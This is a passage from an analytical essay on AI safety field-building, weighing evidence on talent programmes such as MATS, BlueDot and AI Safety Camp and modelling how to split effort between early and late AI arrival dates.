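Hobbhahn's career also shows that student outreach can take years to produce safety research. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, someone handed him a book on superintelligence in his first week of university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, took a master's in machine learning, began a doctorate and started safety research on the side in 2022, seven years later. Adam Kaufman moved faster. He joined a reading group at Harvard, met the head of Redwood Research at a retreat, did MATS there and took time off university to stay on. Bergal chose these cases as examples of success, so they show that the delay varies but don't establish an average.

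In 2023 her team also surveyed a larger group of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked each to name the four most important influences on their career. University groups came first, with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20%. In all, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded.

Bergal lists several weaknesses in the survey. Her team found some respondents through the same organisations it was assessing. Respondents also knew her team was asking, so they may have had its grants in mind. The answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, before AI became a common subject of conversation. A survey of people who entered the field also cannot show how many others attended the same groups and did something else.

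School outreach takes the longest to produce results and, on the available figures, costs the most per year of research. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses models built for the Center for AI Safety in 2023. In these models, a million dollars produces about 5 extra years of good research through the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for school students, 140 through a student group at a leading university, and 340 through research stipends for undergraduates. The models count only technical safety research, which is unfair to Atlas because it had other aims.

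The models also assume that research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, so a year of research eight years from now is worth about a sixth of one today. Someone who expects later research to be more useful, because it can use better AI models and clearer concepts, would rate student programmes much more highly relative to programmes for professionals. The comparison depends heavily on this assumption about timing, which the models do not test.

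Bergal thinks short timelines weaken the case for field-building mainly when the recruits are still at school. A commenter on her post, who expected AI to match top experts in 2028, went further and guessed that about half the people who take up AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI as researchers. The commenter would therefore already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment. Others replied that able newcomers use AI to learn faster, and that most people in AI safety do good by explaining the situation to others, not through research. The commenter agreed that the argument applies much less to policy and communications.

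Short timelines may change which newcomers the field should recruit more than how many. The training programmes have not adjusted much. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, but only about 300 will complete fellowships for other kinds of work. One policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, but when its organisers tried to hire someone to help run it, they heard from only a few qualified people.

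### What programmes know about their own results

Most talent programmes publish figures that make them look good. The best check so far is *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist new to AI safety. None of the 17 published data on a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one published the full cost of each outcome.

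BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 7,000 people have taken part since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each person in that smaller group 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot's seven staff would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers.

The figure of 1,000 is hard to believe on an ordinary definition, because it nearly matches McAleese's count of the whole field in 2025, which 80,000 Hours uses elsewhere in the same article. Either the field is much larger than he thought or BlueDot counts jobs that he would not. The 10% is a guess, and if the true figure is 1%, BlueDot has added ten careers for up to 35 years of staff time. Those ten people would need to work for three and a half years to make up that time, which is fine if transformative AI comes in 2035 but too long if it comes in 2027. At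 10%, BlueDot looks worthwhile on either date.

80,000 Hours itself does field-building. Bergal's team funds both 80,000 Hours and BlueDot, and she commented on a draft of the article, so its agreement with her post adds little independent support.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* is more careful, although the camp's organisers commissioned it. The camp puts newcomers into small teams under a mentor. Arb traced 101 people from three past camps and found 21 who had published on AI afterwards but not before. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

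Arb Research estimated that AI Safety Camp spends roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. MATS costs much more per person. Its stipend of $5,000 a month and computing budget of $8,000 a month come to about $30,000 over ten weeks, before housing, travel and staff. If one fellow in five enters the field because of MATS, each added researcher costs at least $150,000. But MATS fellows are usually further along, and some may have started at the camp, so the two programmes are partly stages of the same route.

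MATS has good data on where its alumni work but not on what they would have done otherwise. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a 2025 survey with 123 replies, and cautions that successful alumni were more likely to answer and that their views of MATS's effect are subjective. Admitting some applicants by lottery would give much better evidence. Suppose MATS picked 40 borderline applicants in each cohort and admitted 20 at random. After a year with three cohorts, it could compare 60 people it admitted with 60 it did not. If 80% of those admitted and 50% of the others ended up in AI safety, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance.

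A proper account of field-building would also subtract the harm done by trainees who go on to make AI more capable. A commenter on Bergal's post pointed out that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were partly products of early efforts to interest people in AI risk. Bergal replied that anyone who counts those companies as a harm should also count the wider movement of people worried about catastrophe as a benefit. Another commenter, writing for MATS, said that eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works in capabilities. That ratio is reassuring about which jobs alumni take, but work in a safety job can also speed up AI.

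### Dividing effort between two dates

Even with perfect figures for each programme, funders would still have to decide how much effort to aim at each date. A toy case published in 2023 shows why the split should favour the earlier date. A planner directs 500 people, the only people working on the problem, and thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 or in 20 years. If it has not arrived after 10 years, all 500 will spend the second decade preparing for the later date. To give both dates the same number of hours, the planner must therefore have all 500 spend the first decade preparing for the earlier date.

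The planner's goal is to reduce risk as much as possible, not to equalize hours, and the best split depends on how quickly extra work loses its value. The calculation below is a new illustration, not a published result. It borrows Cotton-Barratt's assumption that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of work on a problem adds the same benefit.

Let p be the probability of the early date and s the share of effort in the first decade that goes to it. Count the labour available in the first decade as 1 and in the second as G. Work for one date does nothing for the other. The early problem then gets s units of work and the late one gets (1 − s) + G, so the planner should maximise

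p × ln(s) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s + G).

The best split puts the last hour where it does equal good on either problem, which happens when

s = p(1 + G),

up to a maximum of 100%. If the workforce stays constant, G is 1 and the share is twice the probability. A 20% chance of early arrival earns 40% of present effort. In the 2023 case, p is 50% and everyone should work on the early date, as equal hours required. The two answers agree because logarithmic returns happen to favour dividing total hours in proportion to probability.

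Other assumptions give very different shares, as the table shows for a 20% chance of early arrival.

| Assumption changed | Share of present effort for the early date |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| The second decade has twice the labour of the first | 60% |
| The second decade has four times the labour | 100% |
| Half of the work for the early date also helps with the late one | 80% |
| A fifth of the work for the late date also helps with the early one | 20% |
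| Each hour spent now on the late date produces ten hours of later work | 22% |
| Returns follow a square root instead of a logarithm | 12% |

The rows on growth explain much of the disagreement about field-building. If the field will grow whatever anyone does now, future workers can look after the late date and present workers should concentrate on the early one. At the 25% yearly growth of recent times, the second decade would have about nine times the labour of the first, so even a 10% chance of early arrival would justify putting everyone on it. But if growth depends on people who recruit and train now, their work cannot wait. When one hour of present work produces m hours later, the formula becomes

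s = p(1 + G/m),

and for large m the share falls almost to the probability itself.

Some work for the late date, such as building a safety community in China, must still start early. The planner should first set aside the people needed for that work, then apply the formula to the remaining people.

Work that helps at both dates matters as much as growth. Tests of today's models that will still be useful in 2045 are a reason to shift effort towards the early date, while training managers for later years is a reason to shift it towards the later date, because the training also helps soon. A planner who could move many people into such work would not need to know p very accurately.

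### Whether the present mix is too early

Nobody knows what share of effort now goes to preparing for each possible arrival date. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that governments, universities and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus too much on early arrival, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on it. He sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the community is doing.

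In 2015, Cotton-Barratt thought the bias ran the other way. He expected too few people to prepare for AI coming early, because they would look foolish if they spent twenty years doing so and it came late. He noted that people also prefer close, concrete problems, which would draw them to early dates, but he thought the fear of looking foolish was probably stronger. He and Ord could each be right about their own time, since expecting AI within a few years was eccentric in 2015 and is now common among people who build it.

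The available numbers don show how the field divides its effort between short and long timelines. Coefficient Giving's field-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and makes up a third of its AI grantmaking staff, but much of that money may help on short timelines too, since Bergal says many recruits do useful work within a year. Appeals don't measure effort either, because people who expect early AI have more reason to make urgent ones.

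A better survey could ask each organisation how many hours its staff spent on work that would be worth much less if AI research were automated by the end of 2027, and how many on work that would be worth much less if automation took until 2045. The remaining hours would be work that is useful at either date. If that remainder is large, the dispute over timelines matters less than both sides suppose.

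### The same forecast, different jobs

If a field of 500 people aims to put 40% of its effort into preparing for the early date, 200 of them can do this full-time instead of everyone spending two days a week on it. The 200 can be those able to contribute most soon. Two people can therefore accept the same forecast and sensibly prepare for different dates.

Seniority matters because experienced people can act now, while young people gain more from waiting. Citizenship limits which governments a person may work for, and changing it can take years. Contacts are the least fair of these advantages, but they often help soonest. A researcher whose former colleague runs a safety team can get a warning read this week, while a better researcher without that contact waits for a reply.

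Suppose a student could either start work at a safety organisation at the end of 2026 or begin a five-year doctorate. In the job, she would produce 1 unit of useful work a year. During the doctorate, she would produce 0.5 units a year, or 0.8 if her supervisor lets her work on safety, and afterwards 1.5 units a year.

| AI research automated by the end of | Job now | Ordinary doctorate | Doctorate on AI safety |
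|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2035 | 9 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 2045 | 19 | 23.5 | 25 |

In the 2027 scenario, she gives up little by doing the doctorate, because a beginner could do only a year's work by then anyway. In the 2035 scenario, whether the doctorate is worthwhile depends on its topic. Finding the right supervisor probably matters more than whether her median date is 2032 or 2036. She can also leave the doctorate if something more urgent comes up, and Hobbhahn paused his for that reason. The table assumes that she has a real job offer. A student who would otherwise spend a year applying for fellowships would give up even less.

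An information security engineer with 15 years' experience and the same forecast as the student could join a developer's security team after two months' notice. She could instead spend six months retraining as a safety researcher and three more finding a post. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, she would get ten months of work from the direct move and three after retraining, so she would have to be more than three times as useful in research to justify retraining. If she has until the end of 2035, she would need to be only about 7% more useful, and she could reasonably choose whichever job she prefers.

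Managing researchers may suit her better than either, because managers are scarce. But 80,000 Hours reports that people move more easily from direct work into field-building than back, which may worry someone with a mortgage. A commenter on Bergal's post suggested insuring against this risk by paying $2,000 to $5,000 a month, for up to five years, to anyone who tries field-building, fails and cannot find another decent job. The commenter expected few claims, because able people usually find one. No funder seems to have tried this.

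A mid-career official has the most to lose by changing jobs quickly. Suppose she has spent 12 years regulating telecoms for the French government and knows which colleagues can get a decision approved. A research fellowship would take her away from those colleagues for months and teach her to do work that others can already do. If she expects AI very soon, she would do better to keep her job, take a short evening course and make sure her minister has a usable plan before the next incident.

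On a 2035 timeline, she has time to move. The European AI Office needs people who know regulation, and she is eligible to apply. A British official with the same experience and forecast probably isn't, and might go to the AI Security Institute instead. Either could spend four years learning the subject and still reach a senior post before 2035. If AI takes until 2045, both may have retired by then, and training their replacements could be the most useful thing they do.

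### Choices that hold up, and reasons to change them

Some field-building is worth doing under almost any AI timeline. More research managers would let existing teams take on people who are already waiting, and would still be useful in 2035. Short retreats where students meet working researchers are cheap and sometimes produce a hire within months. Bergal finds that such events can help even when they are not outstanding, but that most books, blogs and videos reach few people, while a handful reach a great many. An organiser of ordinary ability should therefore probably run a retreat before starting a newsletter.

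People in direct work can also do some field-building alongside it. Bergal quotes a comment by Greenblatt, who thinks they should spend more of their time on it. A researcher who mentors someone one afternoon a week loses a tenth of her own output and may add another researcher to the field, so she risks little if she is wrong about timelines.

Funders can keep slow programmes running without committing to fund them at full size. A student-run university group costs little, and would be hard to restart in 2030 if its funder closed it in 2027. One-year grants suit fellowships, which can expand or shrink with each cohort, but they suit doctorates badly because students need to know that the money will last. Cotton-Barratt cautions against following any formula too closely. He estimates that work aimed at early and late dates has broadly similar value, so an excellent opportunity for one date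 usually beats an ordinary one for the other.

The mix should still change when the evidence does. If independent evaluators find at a second company the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic, that would be a reason to move effort towards the early date and recruit fewer people for junior research. The same would be true if AI agents answered open research questions well enough to satisfy the people who posed them, which they failed to do in two cases in 2026. Slow projects deserve a larger share of effort if the tasks that AI completes inside several companies stop getting longer, investors withdraw, or governments agree to a pause they can verify.

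Other signs help funders judge what the field lacks, rather than when advanced AI will arrive. If fellows begin waiting longer for jobs, funders should pay for supervisors before they pay for more fellows, whatever timeline they expect. If a programme chose among applicants by lottery and those it rejected did just as well as those it admitted, funders should close the programme.

Whether to move people also depends on how much the forecast changes. Under the simplest version of the formula, raising the estimated chance of early arrival from 20% to 22% moves 20 of the 500 people, and the cost of retraining them could easily exceed the gain. Raising it to 30% moves 100. A funder can make the smaller adjustment through new recruits and grants, and let people finish useful work they have already started.
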